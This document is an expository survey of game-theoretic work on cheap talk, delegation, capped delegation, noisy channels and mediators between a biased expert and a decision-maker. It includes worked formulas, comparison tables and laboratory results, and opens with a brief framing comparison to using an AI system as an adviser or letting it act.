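# Mediated, Multi-Round and Multi-Expert Communication as an Alternative to Delegation

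## Asking a biased expert or letting it decide

A decision-maker who lacks information that an expert has can ask for advice and then act, or let the expert decide. Economists and game theorists call the first option communication and the second delegation. Asking for advice keeps the decision-maker in control, but an expert with different preferences has reason to slant its report. Delegation makes full use of the expert's knowledge, but the expert will use it to pursue its own preferences. Ministers face this choice with their departments, and chief executives with the heads of their divisions. Economists have studied it formally since the 1980s, at first with a single expert who speaks once. Researchers later added mediators, several rounds of conversation and panels of experts to study how much more a decision-maker can learn without giving up the decision. The same choice arises with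 an AI system, which a person can use as an adviser or allow to act by itself. The system may know more than the person but have somewhat different aims.

### The standard model

Most of this work starts from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which has an expert and a decision-maker. Only the expert knows the *state*, meaning the fact on which the right action depends, such as the interest rate that would best suit the economy. The expert sends a message, the decision-maker reads it and chooses an action, and the game ends.

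In the version theorists use most, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants the action y to equal θ and suffers a loss of (y − θ)². The expert wants it to equal θ + b and suffers (y − θ − b)². The expert's *bias*, b, is positive, the same in every state, and known to both parties. Both want a higher action when the state is higher, but they disagree about the level. From here on, "loss" means the decision-maker's expected squared distance between action and state.

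The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff, they bind no one, and the decision-maker cannot verify them. In *one-shot talk*, the expert sends one message and the decision-maker then acts.

In an equilibrium of this game, the expert has a plan for what to send in each state, the decision-maker has a plan for what to do after each message, and neither could gain by changing its own plan alone. The decision-maker also draws the correct statistical inference from what she hears. With squared losses, her best action is the average of the states that the message leaves possible, and her loss is the variance that remains around that average. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses a consequence of this: the expert's own expected loss equals the decision-maker's loss plus b². Talk cannot shift the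 action upward on average, because the decision-maker corrects for any slant she expects. So before the expert learns the state, it too would like communication to be as informative as possible, and their interests diverge only once it knows the state.

### Why the report shrinks to intervals

*Full revelation*, an equilibrium in which the decision-maker learns the state exactly, is impossible with one biased expert and one message. Suppose b = 0.1, the state is 0.5, and the decision-maker believes whatever the expert reports. If the expert reports 0.5, the decision-maker chooses 0.5, but the expert prefers 0.6 and can get it by reporting 0.6. The decision-maker cannot fix this by subtracting 0.1 from every report, because an expert who expects the discount adds it back.

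Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the expert says only whether the state is below or above some cutoff. The decision-maker responds to "low" with the midpoint of the lower interval and to "high" with the midpoint of the upper one. The expert will report honestly only if it is indifferent between the two messages when the state is at the cutoff. If the intervals were equally wide, both midpoints would be equally far from the cutoff, and the expert, whose ideal action is b above the cutoff, would prefer "high". The upper interval must therefore be wider, so that "high" leads to an action that is too high even for the expert.

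If the lower interval has width w and the upper one has width w′, the low action lies w/2 + b below the expert's ideal point at the cutoff, and the high action lies w′/2 − b above it. These distances must be equal, so w′ = w + 4b. When the two intervals fill the range from 0 to 1, the cutoff is ½ − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The decision-maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert who sees a state of 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either choice.

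The same argument applies at every boundary when there are more intervals, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.05, for instance, three intervals fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The expert's reports are precise at the bottom of the range, where they run against its interest, and get vaguer in the direction of its bias. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through this construction at an introductory level.

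The growing widths also limit how many intervals there can be. If N intervals fill a range of length 1, the lowest has width 1/N − 2b(N − 1), and that number has to be positive. So the largest possible N is the largest integer for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The loss inside an interval of width w is w²/12, and a state falls in that interval with probability w. Adding up w³/12 over all the intervals gives the decision-maker's loss:

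1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the loss from N equal intervals, and the remainder is the additional loss from their being unequal. At b = 0.1 two intervals are possible, since 2 · 2 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.4, but three are not, since 2 · 3 · 2 · 0.1 = 1.2. The loss with two intervals is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.0308, compared with 1/12, or about 0.0833, for a decision-maker who receives no message and chooses ½. A single message from a moderately biased expert thus removes more than half of the loss. Once b reaches ¼, two intervals are no longer possible and one-shot talk conveys no information.

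All of this describes only the best equilibrium. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum, including one interval, where the expert conveys no information. Economists call this one-interval equilibrium *babbling*, and it exists at any bias, however small. The expert has no reason to choose its words carefully when the decision-maker ignores every message, and the decision-maker is right to ignore messages that carry no information.

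The expert also can't break out of an uninformative equilibrium by saying something unexpected. The decision-maker can treat an unfamiliar message like a familiar one, and since messages don't directly affect payoffs, the expert then gains nothing by sending it. Theorists usually assume that the parties settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both prefer it before the state is known. That is a reasonable guess about two parties who have dealt with each other for a while, but the model does not guarantee it. At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0308 in the equilibrium with the most intervals and 0.0833 in the uninformative one.

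### Handing over the decision

Under *full delegation*, the expert chooses the action without restriction. It picks θ + b in every state, so the decision-maker's loss is exactly b². There is no coordination problem, because the expert has one best choice in each state. At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, about a third of the loss under the best one-shot talk.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to communicate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform case, the loss from delegation is b² and the loss from talk is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. When talk is informative, N is at least 2, so the second term is at least b² and the total is strictly larger. Delegation is therefore strictly better at every bias at which one-shot talk can convey any information.

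When talk conveys nothing, the decision-maker's alternative to delegation is to choose ½ without any information from the expert, for a loss of 1/12. Delegation is better if b² < 1/12, or b below about 0.289. So for biases between 0.25 and 0.289, the expert's advice conveys nothing, but letting the expert decide is still better than deciding without it. Above 0.289, the decision-maker should keep the decision and act on what she already knows.

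The size of the advantage depends on how fast each loss falls as the bias shrinks. Under delegation the action misses by b, so the loss is b². Under talk the miss depends on the width of the intervals, which shrinks more slowly than b. N intervals, each 4b wider than the last, take up a length of roughly 2bN², so only about 1/√(2b) of them fit between 0 and 1, and their average width is about √(2b). The loss is roughly proportional to the square of that width, and so to b. For small biases it is close to b/3. Dividing the bias by a hundred divides the loss from talk by about a hundred and the loss from delegation by ten thousand.

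A small bias harms communication more than one might expect because the decision-maker cannot simply correct for it. The expert is tempted to exaggerate slightly in every state, and only coarse language removes that temptation. An expert with b = 0.01 has almost the same preferences as the decision-maker, yet can credibly distinguish only seven intervals, and the loss is about 33 times what it would be if the expert made the decision.

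The expert also prefers delegation, which is less surprising. At b = 0.1, its loss falls from 0.0408 under the best one-shot talk to zero under delegation.

Dessein found that keeping a veto as protection when delegating typically makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict with the expert is extreme. The veto turns the expert's choice back into a proposal that the decision-maker will interpret and may reject, which brings back some of the strategic behaviour that delegation had removed.

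### Delegation with a limit

The expert always wants to go too high, so the decision-maker can let it choose freely up to a ceiling. This restriction is cruder than a veto but works better. Goltsman and colleagues prove that in the uniform model the best ceiling is 1 − b, for any bias b up to ½. Under this *capped delegation*, the expert gets its ideal action θ + b when the state θ is below 1 − 2b and picks the ceiling in higher states.

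The loss has two parts. States below 1 − 2b cost b² each. In the remaining stretch, of length 2b, the action stays at 1 − b while the state runs from b below it to b above it, which adds 2b³/3. The total is

b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.1 that is about 0.0087, compared with 0.01 without the ceiling. The gain is slight for small biases because the ceiling rarely binds. But the ceiling matters a good deal when the bias is large, because capped delegation is better than a blind choice up to b = ½, well past the point where full delegation stops being worthwhile.

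| Bias b | Intervals in best one-shot talk | Loss, one-shot talk | Loss, full delegation | Loss, capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

The theorem of Goltsman and colleagues covers ceilings and every other binding rule that turns the expert's report into an action, including rules that pick the action partly at random. Earlier work had shown that a ceiling is the best rule without randomness, but randomness might have helped, since an uncertain outcome can deter exaggeration. Roughly, they argue that to bring the action closer to the state in low states, the rule has to make higher reports unattractive, which it can do only by making the higher actions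 riskier. The added risk then has to persist for every higher state, or experts in states just below would exaggerate to avoid it. All that variance hurts the decision-maker more than the closer match in low states helps.

This result implies that with one fully informed expert and no payments between the parties, no arrangement can bring the loss at b = 0.1 below 0.0087, even with several rounds of talk or a mediator who can only recommend. When b is above ½, the best binding rule ignores the expert, so no form of talk helps either.

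Capped delegation requires a commitment from the decision-maker that the loss formula leaves out. Suppose b = 0.1 and the expert picks 0.5. The decision-maker can infer that the state is 0.4, and she would like to overrule the expert and take 0.4. If she can do so, the expert will foresee it, its choice becomes only a message, and both parties are back in cheap talk. She needs no commitment at the ceiling, because when the expert picks 1 − b, the state lies between 1 − 2b and 1 and averages 1 − b, so she has no wish to change the choice. But she must credibly promise not to overrule the expert below the ceiling, where she can tell how far it has overshot. Full delegation requires the same promise over the whole range.

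Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a weaker commitment. The decision-maker restricts herself to a list of actions, then chooses from it after hearing the expert. The best list is finite, and every action on it is somewhat to the expert's side of what she would choose if unrestricted. Because the available actions are already shifted toward the expert's preference, the expert has less to gain from exaggeration and reports more accurately. The decision-maker can do better this way than under full delegation. In the uniform model she cannot do better than under capped delegation, because a restricted list is one of the binding rules that the theorem covers, but limiting her own options may be easier than giving up the decision.

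### What people do in the laboratory

Many organisations keep decisions at the top, which fits poorly with the case for delegation. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, list assumptions behind that case: the decision-maker knows the expert's bias, the expert knows the state fully, and the decision-maker has no private information. If the bias is uncertain, communication becomes more effective and either option can be better. The case also depends on there being a continuum of actions. When the decision is yes or no, following the expert's recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the expert decide.

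Behaviour could also depart from equilibrium. Experts may dislike lying, and decision-makers may dislike giving up control. The relevant experiments test whether people hand over decisions when doing so benefits them, and how much experts reveal. They use a few states and actions instead of the continuum, so they do not measure the gap between b/3 and b².

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had participants play two games in which the decision-maker either fully delegated the choice to an expert or kept it and received the expert's message. In one game, the expert's favourite action was the decision-maker's worst in both states, but the two ranked the other actions the same way. Delegating was therefore worse for the decision-maker than keeping control and learning nothing. Decision-makers almost always kept control, and experts told the truth. The other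 game had no such harmful action, but the parties' interests matched in only one of the two states, so the expert always had a reason to claim that this state held. In equilibrium, the expert's message in that game is uninformative, and delegation gives the decision-maker a higher payoff than keeping control.

Most choices in this second game were for delegation, as predicted, but a non-negligible share of decision-makers kept their authority, and some experts shared information they would have withheld in equilibrium. Lai and Lim explain the reluctance to delegate with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. Decision-makers who kept control expected their experts to be less than fully strategic. The experts' behaviour supported this expectation, so the reluctance was probably not all a mistake.

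The decision-makers in those games could not delegate with restrictions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added that option in an experiment with 466 participants in Amsterdam, who were called managers and workers in the instructions. Only the expert saw which of four states held, and the decision was among three projects, A, B and C. In three of the states, both parties wanted the same project. In the fourth, the conflict state, A gave the decision-maker 120 points and the expert 10, C gave the decision-maker 10 and the expert 120, and B was a compromise that gave each 80. The researchers set the probability that the parties' interests agreed at 75%, 60% or 40%. Participants spent twenty rounds with communication and twenty with delegation before the decision-makers began to choose between the two.

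| | Interests agree 75% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker chose to delegate | 37% | 35% | 29% |
| Delegated with all three projects allowed | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Link between state and message (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Same link in the pure-strategy equilibrium | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Expert open about the conflict when it occurred | 2% | 7% | 12% |

Whether these decision-makers delegated too little depends on which equilibrium is the standard. At 75% agreement, the decision-maker would average 72.5 points under full delegation and 67.5 under the best talk without randomisation. By that standard, the 63% who kept control were wrong. But in another equilibrium, the expert in the conflict state sometimes claims the state where B is best and sometimes the one where C is best. The decision-maker responds to the claim for C by choosing at random between A and C. This gives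 her about 74 points on average, slightly more than delegation. Actual play broadly resembled this equilibrium, but with different frequencies.

In the last ten rounds of some sessions, the only alternative to communication was full delegation, and just 15% of decision-makers chose it at 60% agreement and 6% at 40%. Avoiding it was reasonable, because full delegation earns fewer points than the alternatives at these levels of conflict. At 60% agreement it earns 60 points, compared with at least 70 from equilibrium communication. At 40% it earns 43, compared with 83 from always choosing A.

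When delegation was compulsory, decision-makers allowed fewer projects as agreement fell, much as theory predicts. They allowed an average of 2.6 at 75% agreement, 1.9 at 60% and 1.7 at 40%. Experts rarely retaliated against these limits. When the decision-maker had ruled out C and it turned out to be the option both wanted, experts picked the worst option for both in only 3% to 10% of cases. This is mildly encouraging for capped delegation, which would be less attractive if experts punished decision-makers for setting limits.

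Experts revealed more than the equilibria without randomisation predict, especially at 40% agreement, where messages should have carried no information. They nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and nearly always hid the conflict when there was one. But the extra information helped decision-makers little. At 40% agreement, they used the messages and earned less than they would have by ignoring every message and choosing A. They earned significantly more from communication than from delegation at 60% agreement, but the difference was not significant at the other two levels.

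Experts' general honesty explains little of this. In a separate task that paid experts more for reporting a higher number, 34% always reported truthfully, yet hardly anyone in the main game was open about the conflict. The form of the message had some effect. At 60% agreement, experts who could make only factual statements about the state were truthful about the conflict 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those who could only recommend a project.

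Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof give more weight to the explanation that some decision-makers are credulous. If one in twenty takes every message at face value and the rest ignore messages and pick A, an expert who knows that B is best for both parties gains by saying so, because it works one time in twenty and otherwise nothing is lost. Babbling then breaks down, even though nearly everyone is still fully strategic. The evidence for this is indirect, because their measures of individual credulity and lying aversion did not strongly predict how people behaved when they communicated. In the 2016 version of the study, they had concluded that neither trait appeared to drive the result.

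## Noise and neutral mediators

At a bias of 0.1, the best one-shot talk leaves the decision-maker with a loss of 0.0308, while capped delegation leaves 0.0087. Making the channel between the two parties less reliable can recover a little of the difference while the decision-maker keeps the decision. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces this idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a sender communicates by carrier pigeon.

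The sender knows which of two states holds, and it wants to reveal the first and hide the second. Suppose it sends a pigeon only in the first state. If pigeons always arrive, the receiver can infer the second state when none comes, so the sender will send one in that state too, and the pigeons become uninformative. If half of all pigeons get lost, a missing pigeon is only weak evidence of the second state. The sender is then willing to send nothing in that state, and a pigeon that does arrive is informative.

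### A channel that loses messages

Blume, Board and Kawamura apply this to the uniform model. With a small probability, the decision-maker receives a random message instead of the one the expert sent, and she cannot tell when this happens. The outcome is the same in a version that is easier to follow, where messages sometimes disappear and the expert may also choose to send nothing.

Suppose b = 0.1 and one message in 126 is lost. The expert stays silent when the state is below 0.04, sends "middle" when it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and sends "high" above that. After "middle" or "high", the decision-maker knows the interval and chooses its midpoint, 0.18 or 0.66. Silence usually means that the state is below 0.04, where the average is 0.02. But about one silence in six comes from a lost message, and then the state averages 0.52. Her best response to silence is the weighted average of 0.02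 and 0.52, exactly 0.1.

The expert has no reason to deviate. At a state of 0.04 it wants an action of 0.14, halfway between 0.1 and 0.18. At 0.32 it wants 0.42, halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. The decision-maker's loss is 0.0300, slightly less than the 0.0308 she gets when every message arrives.

Without noise, there is no equilibrium with three intervals at this bias. If the expert admitted that the state was below 0.04, it would get an action of 0.02. It wants at least 0.1, so it would rather exaggerate. Lost messages raise the response to silence from 0.02 to 0.1. The expert then loses much less by admitting to a low state, which makes a third interval possible.

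Blume and colleagues separate the gain from the two effects that reduce it. If the decision-maker could have the three intervals without noise, her loss would fall from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The information lost with the missing messages adds back about 0.0004. Not knowing whether a silence was deliberate adds a further 0.0015, because it makes her response too high for the low states and too low for most of the others. The net gain is about 0.0008 at a noise level of 1/126, which is the best level for this bias.

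A small enough amount of noise helps at every bias below ½, except at isolated values such as 1/8, 1/18 and 1/32. For biases between ¼ and ½, where one-shot talk conveys nothing, any amount of noise lets some information through. The result doesn't depend on the parties' dislike of risk, since noise can also help when losses grow in proportion to distance rather than to its square.

No one has to set the noise level exactly. If some messages are more reliable than others, and the range of error rates includes the best one, the expert can use messages with about the right reliability, and some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the best outcome.

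However, noise makes it harder for the parties to coordinate on an equilibrium. Babbling is still an equilibrium, and the noisy game also has a continuum of equilibria near each informative equilibrium of the noiseless game. These differ in how many messages the expert uses for each interval of states.

### The limit on what a mediator can achieve

A noisy channel is a simple kind of *mediator*, a third party who hears the expert in private and recommends an action to the decision-maker, who is free to ignore it. A neutral mediator has no stake in the action and follows a rule that both parties know in advance. The rule may involve chance and may be far more complicated than occasionally losing a message, so a mediator might do much better than a noisy channel.

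Goltsman and colleagues find that it cannot. Their analysis relies on the *revelation principle*, a standard result in game theory. Under this principle, any procedure a mediator uses can be replaced by a simpler one with the same outcome, in which the expert reports the state truthfully to the mediator and the decision-maker follows the mediator's recommendation. The analysis therefore only needs to cover rules that meet two conditions.

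- **Truth-telling:** in every state θ, an honest report gives the expert the lowest expected value of (y − θ − b)² that it can get from any report.
- **Obedience:** when the mediator recommends y, the states that could have led to this recommendation average y, so the decision-maker has no wish to choose anything else.

Together these conditions almost determine the loss. Obedience implies that the decision-maker's loss L equals 1/12 − Var(y), where Var(y) is the variance of the recommendations. Recommendations that vary more carry more information.

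Truth-telling restricts the expert's expected loss in each state, ℓ(θ). The expert could always imitate an expert in a neighbouring state, so honesty is optimal only if ℓ changes at the rate

ℓ′(θ) = −2(m(θ) − θ − b),

where m(θ) is the average recommendation in state θ. Adding up these changes from state 0 gives the expert's loss in every other state. Averaging over states, and using obedience to replace the terms in m(θ), gives an average loss for the expert of

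ℓ(0) + b − 1/6 + 2Var(y).

The expert's average loss is also L + b², as in any equilibrium where the decision-maker responds optimally. Setting the two expressions equal and substituting 1/12 − L for Var(y) gives

L = [b(1 − b) + ℓ(0)] / 3.

A mediator can still affect only ℓ(0), the expert's loss in the lowest state. Since this cannot be negative, the decision-maker's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches this bound exactly when the expert in state 0 is certain to get its preferred action, b.

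The formula also covers talk without a mediator. At b = 0.2, the best one-shot talk has its cutoff at 0.1, so an expert in state 0 gets an action of 0.05 when it wants 0.2. The expert's loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The formula then gives (0.16 + 0.0225)/3, which is the familiar 0.0608. One-shot talk falls short of the bound because the action at the bottom of the range is too far from the one the expert wants.

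At b = 1/8, the lower of the two intervals runs from 0 to ¼, so the lowest action is its midpoint, 1/8, which is exactly what the expert wants in state 0. The lowest action also equals b at 1/18, 1/32 and every other bias of the form 1/(2N²), which is why noise cannot help there. At other biases, if the bottom interval has midpoint b, the remaining states cannot be divided into equilibrium intervals, so the mediator has to use chance to raise the lowest action to b.

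### The best rule at a bias of 0.2

The noisy channel of Blume, Board and Kawamura reaches the bound at its optimal noise level, and Goltsman and colleagues restate it as a rule for a mediator. For b = 0.2, the mediator ignores the expert's report with probability 1/16 and recommends 0.2. Otherwise it recommends 0.2 if the reported state is below 0.2 and 0.6 if it is above.

Consider the decision-maker. A recommendation of 0.6 can come only from states between 0.2 and 1, which average 0.6, so she follows it. A recommendation of 0.2 has two possible origins. States below 0.2 produce it with a total probability of 0.2, and they average 0.1. States above 0.2 produce it one time in sixteen, with a total probability of 0.05, and they average 0.6. The overall average is

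(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.2,

so she follows this recommendation as well.

The mediator ignores the expert's report one time in sixteen, and the report then makes no difference. Otherwise, the expert is choosing between actions 0.2 and 0.6. It prefers 0.6 when its ideal action, θ + 0.2, is above the midpoint, 0.4, that is, when the state θ is above 0.2. Honest reporting is therefore optimal in every state.

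Three cases contribute to the loss:

- States below 0.2 contribute 0.0027.
- States above 0.2 with the recommendation 0.6 contribute 0.0400.
- States above 0.2 with the recommendation 0.2 contribute 0.0107.

The total is 0.2 × 0.8/3, or 0.0533. That is about an eighth less than the 0.0608 from one-shot talk, but more than the 0.04 from full delegation.

The randomisation raises the decision-maker's loss above the 0.0433 she would incur if she could simply learn whether the state was above or below 0.2. But no expert would report honestly at that cutoff without the mediator's occasional "mistake". The expert could not make the mistake itself, because whenever the state is above 0.2 it strictly prefers the action 0.6 and so would never send the low message. A mediator that only relayed or withheld information would add nothing, since the expert can do both unaided.

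For any bias b between 1/8 and 1/2, the best rule has this two-interval form, with a cutoff of (1 − 2b)/3 and recommendations of b and (2 − b)/3. The mediator ignores the report with probability (8b − 1)/(8 + 8b). Smaller biases allow more intervals. Other rules reach the same bound, and for biases up to 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation reach it without a mediator.

### Mediation compared with delegation

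The expected loss is b² under full delegation and b(1 − b)/3 under the best mediation. Mediation is better when 1 − b < 3b, or b > ¼. One-shot talk is informative only when b is below ¼, and at every such bias full delegation is better than the best mediation.

At b = 0.27, mediation is better than full delegation. The mediator ignores the report about 11% of the time and recommends 0.27. Otherwise, it recommends 0.27 for states below about 0.153 and 0.577 for higher states. The loss is 0.0657, compared with 0.0729 under full delegation and 0.0833 when the decision-maker chooses ½ without advice.

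| Bias b | Best one-shot talk | Best mediation | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0657 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Mediation never beats capped delegation. If a rule makes the expert report honestly when the mediator's recommendation is optional, it also does so when the recommendation is binding, because the decision-maker would follow it anyway. Every mediated outcome is therefore available as a binding rule, and the best binding rule is the ceiling of 1 − b. The loss under this ceiling is lower than under the best mediation by b(1 − 2b)²/3, which is positive at every bias below ½.

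By the same reasoning, a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation between the parties. So binding rules do at least as well as mediation, which does at least as well as direct talk. Goltsman and colleagues show that direct talk with a fixed limit on the number of rounds matches mediation only when the bias is at most 1/8 or when it is at least ½, a level at which no form of talk helps.

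Mediation helps least when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, the best mediator reduces the loss from one-shot talk by only about one part in 5,000. The loss with a mediator is still about b/3 for small biases, so mediation does little to close the gap with delegation. A mediator is most useful when the bias is between ¼ and ½ and the decision-maker cannot commit to a ceiling.

It is less clear how often this occurs outside the uniform model. Ivanov (2014) gives a simple condition for mediation to be better than an uninformed decision, and uses it to identify other settings in which mediation helps even though every equilibrium of direct talk is uninformative.

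### Whether the mediator will randomise

Unlike delegation, mediation doesn't require the decision-maker to promise not to overrule the expert, because she always wants to follow the mediator's recommendation. But it does require that she never see the expert's report and that the mediator actually randomise.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the mediator shares the decision-maker's preferences. When it hears that the state is above 0.2, it would rather recommend 0.6 every time than follow the lottery. If the decision-maker expects this, she infers from a recommendation of 0.2 that the state is below 0.2, and chooses 0.1. An expert who sees a state of 0.18 then does better by claiming a higher one. The cutoff and both actions keep falling until the cutoff reaches 0.1, which is the outcome of one-shot talk. The same thing happens if the decision-maker can see the raw report. Her loyal assistant is therefore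 a poor mediator unless the assistant can commit to the lottery.

A mediator with different interests may randomise willingly. Ivanov's *Communication via a strategic mediator* (2010) proves that for any bias of the expert, some self-interested mediator serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one. For example, a mediator with a bias of −0.2, who wants actions to be 0.2 below the state, can carry out the rule for b = 0.2. When it hears that the state is above 0.2, its ideal action is on average 0.4, so it is indifferent between recommending 0.2 and 0.6 and is willing to choose 0.2 one time in sixteen. When it hears that the state is below 0.2, it strictly prefers to recommend 0.2. This is an equilibrium with the same loss of 0.0533.

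But an indifferent mediator has no reason to prefer the right odds, and the decision-maker has to find a mediator whose bias opposes the expert's by the right amount.

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, studied chains of intermediaries who all have their own interests. Here too, adding intermediaries can improve the information that reaches the decision-maker only if someone randomises. A mediator biased in the same direction as the expert can also help, but only if direct talk already conveys some information. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert* establishes this in a version of the model with discrete states.

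The mediator supplies a form of commitment, so an expert that could commit on its own would not need one. Goltsman and colleagues note that if the expert could commit to a way of reporting before it learned the state, it would choose complete honesty. The decision-maker's loss would then be zero, which is lower than under any form of delegation.

Theorists call communication by a sender with this power *Bayesian persuasion*. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, found that adding one self-interested mediator never benefits such a sender. This makes sense if the sender already has the commitment a mediator would provide. Surprisingly, adding a second mediator sometimes benefits the sender.

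Survey researchers have a method that needs no trusted mediator. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, describe how the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or tax evasion. The respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows one to four, they answer whether they have the sensitive trait. If it shows five or six, they answer whether they lack it. The researcher learns little about one person from a "yes" but can still estimate how common the trait is.

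No one can check that respondents follow the die roll, so the method works only if they get some satisfaction from telling the truth. In a laboratory test that paid people for honesty, they answered more truthfully with the die than without it, though not always.

### Delegating through an intermediary

A decision-maker may have no direct access to the expert. For instance, a minister may have to deal with a junior official through a senior one. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses this case in the uniform model. The minister can either delegate to the senior official, who may pass some of that authority on to the informed junior, or keep the decision and hear the junior's information through the senior.

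If the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, delegation works as well as it would without the senior. The minister forbids actions above 1 − b, where b is the junior's bias, and the senior then lets the junior choose any permitted action. At b = 0.2 the loss is 0.0293, the same as under ordinary capped delegation.

Delegation can fail badly if the senior's bias is opposed to the junior's. If the junior's bias is 0.2 and the senior's is −0.2, the senior won't let the junior choose anything above 0.4, and the minister cannot make the senior allow more. By Liang's formula, the minister's loss is 0.0827, hardly better than the 0.0833 from a blind choice. Yet −0.2 is the mediator bias that can reduce the loss from talk to 0.0533. So Dessein's finding that delegation beats informative communication does not always hold when the decision-maker must go through an intermediary.

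### Mediation in the laboratory

The theory requires the expert to trust the noise to protect it, and the decision-maker to take the noise into account when she interprets what she hears. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested whether people manage this with 456 students in Hong Kong, who each played 60 rounds in a fixed role. There were two equally likely states, s and t, and the decision-maker had three actions. In the table below, the expert's payoff comes first.

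| | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

Without information, the decision-maker does best by choosing R, which gives her an average payoff of 95. Both parties would gain if the expert could credibly reveal state s. But if the decision-maker believed the expert, an expert in state t would get 10 by telling the truth and 80 by claiming s. Direct talk is therefore uninformative in equilibrium.

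In the mediated version, a computer always passed on "t" but changed "s" to "t" half the time, and everyone knew this. If experts are honest, a decision-maker who hears "t" believes there is a one-third chance that the state is s, and R is her best choice. An expert in state t can then earn 130 by telling the truth. The decision-maker's expected payoff rises to 100.

| Last ten rounds | Direct talk | Mediated talk |
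|---|---|---|
| Experts in state t who sent the message for t | 12% | 75% |
| Decision-maker's average payoff | 85.6 | 90.4 |
| Decision-maker's payoff in equilibrium | 95 | 100 |
| Expert's average payoff | 80.9 | 85.8 |
| Expert's payoff in equilibrium | 95 | 107.5 |

The experts responded to the mediator much as theory predicts. Under direct talk, 39% of those in state t were honest in the first ten rounds, but this fell to 12% as they learned. Under mediation, honesty stayed between 75% and 79%. The mediator also raised decision-makers' payoffs by almost exactly the predicted five points, but payoffs with and without it were about ten points lower than predicted. Even with the mediator, decision-makers earned less than the 95 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing R.

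Part of the problem was that decision-makers read too much into the mediator's messages. After hearing "t", 23% chose C, which makes sense only if "t" is reliable. Given the mediator's rule, no belief about the expert's behaviour could justify this choice. The pattern fits a population in which about a fifth of the players act as if there were no mediator. These errors occurred even though the experimenters had made the task somewhat easier than it would be under the theoretically optimal rule. That rule passes on "s" more often but leaves the decision-maker indifferent between R and C after hearing "t", which the experimenters wanted to avoid.

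Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested an optimal mediation rule. Two players had to divide a resource worth 100, and each was either strong or weak, which only that player knew. If they failed to agree, they fought, and the resource shrank to 70. A strong player took all of it from a weak one, and players of equal strength shared it. In one treatment, the players sent messages to each other before making demands. In another, they sent confidential messages to a computer that followed the optimal rule, and the experimenters displayed that rule on a screen.

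Confidentiality made people more honest. When half of the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness to the mediator 57% of the time and to each other 31% of the time. When a third were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator than without. In the best equilibrium, mediation would have produced peace in 87.5% of cases when half of the players were strong and in 78% when a third were, but the observed rates were well below both.

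The rule for the case with equal numbers of strong and weak players shows why mediation can be fragile. The mediator sometimes proposes an even split without revealing whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has been honest, a strong player who receives this proposal faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. If even a few weak players have claimed to be strong, the opponent is more likely to be weak, and fighting is better than accepting. A little dishonesty can therefore greatly increase conflict, even though each player who deviates from the equilibrium loses very little.

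The uniform model with one expert is less fragile in this respect, because the decision-maker can adjust her action slightly when the expert is slightly dishonest. But it depends just as much on the mediator's commitment, which Casella and colleagues also examined by letting participants act as mediators. The best rule requires the mediator to refuse to help in some cases, so that weak players have a reason not to pose as strong. The human mediators could not commit to this. Weak players were honest with them 38% of the time when half of the players were strong and 49% of the time when a third were. They were honest with human mediators more often than with their opponents, but less often than with the computer.

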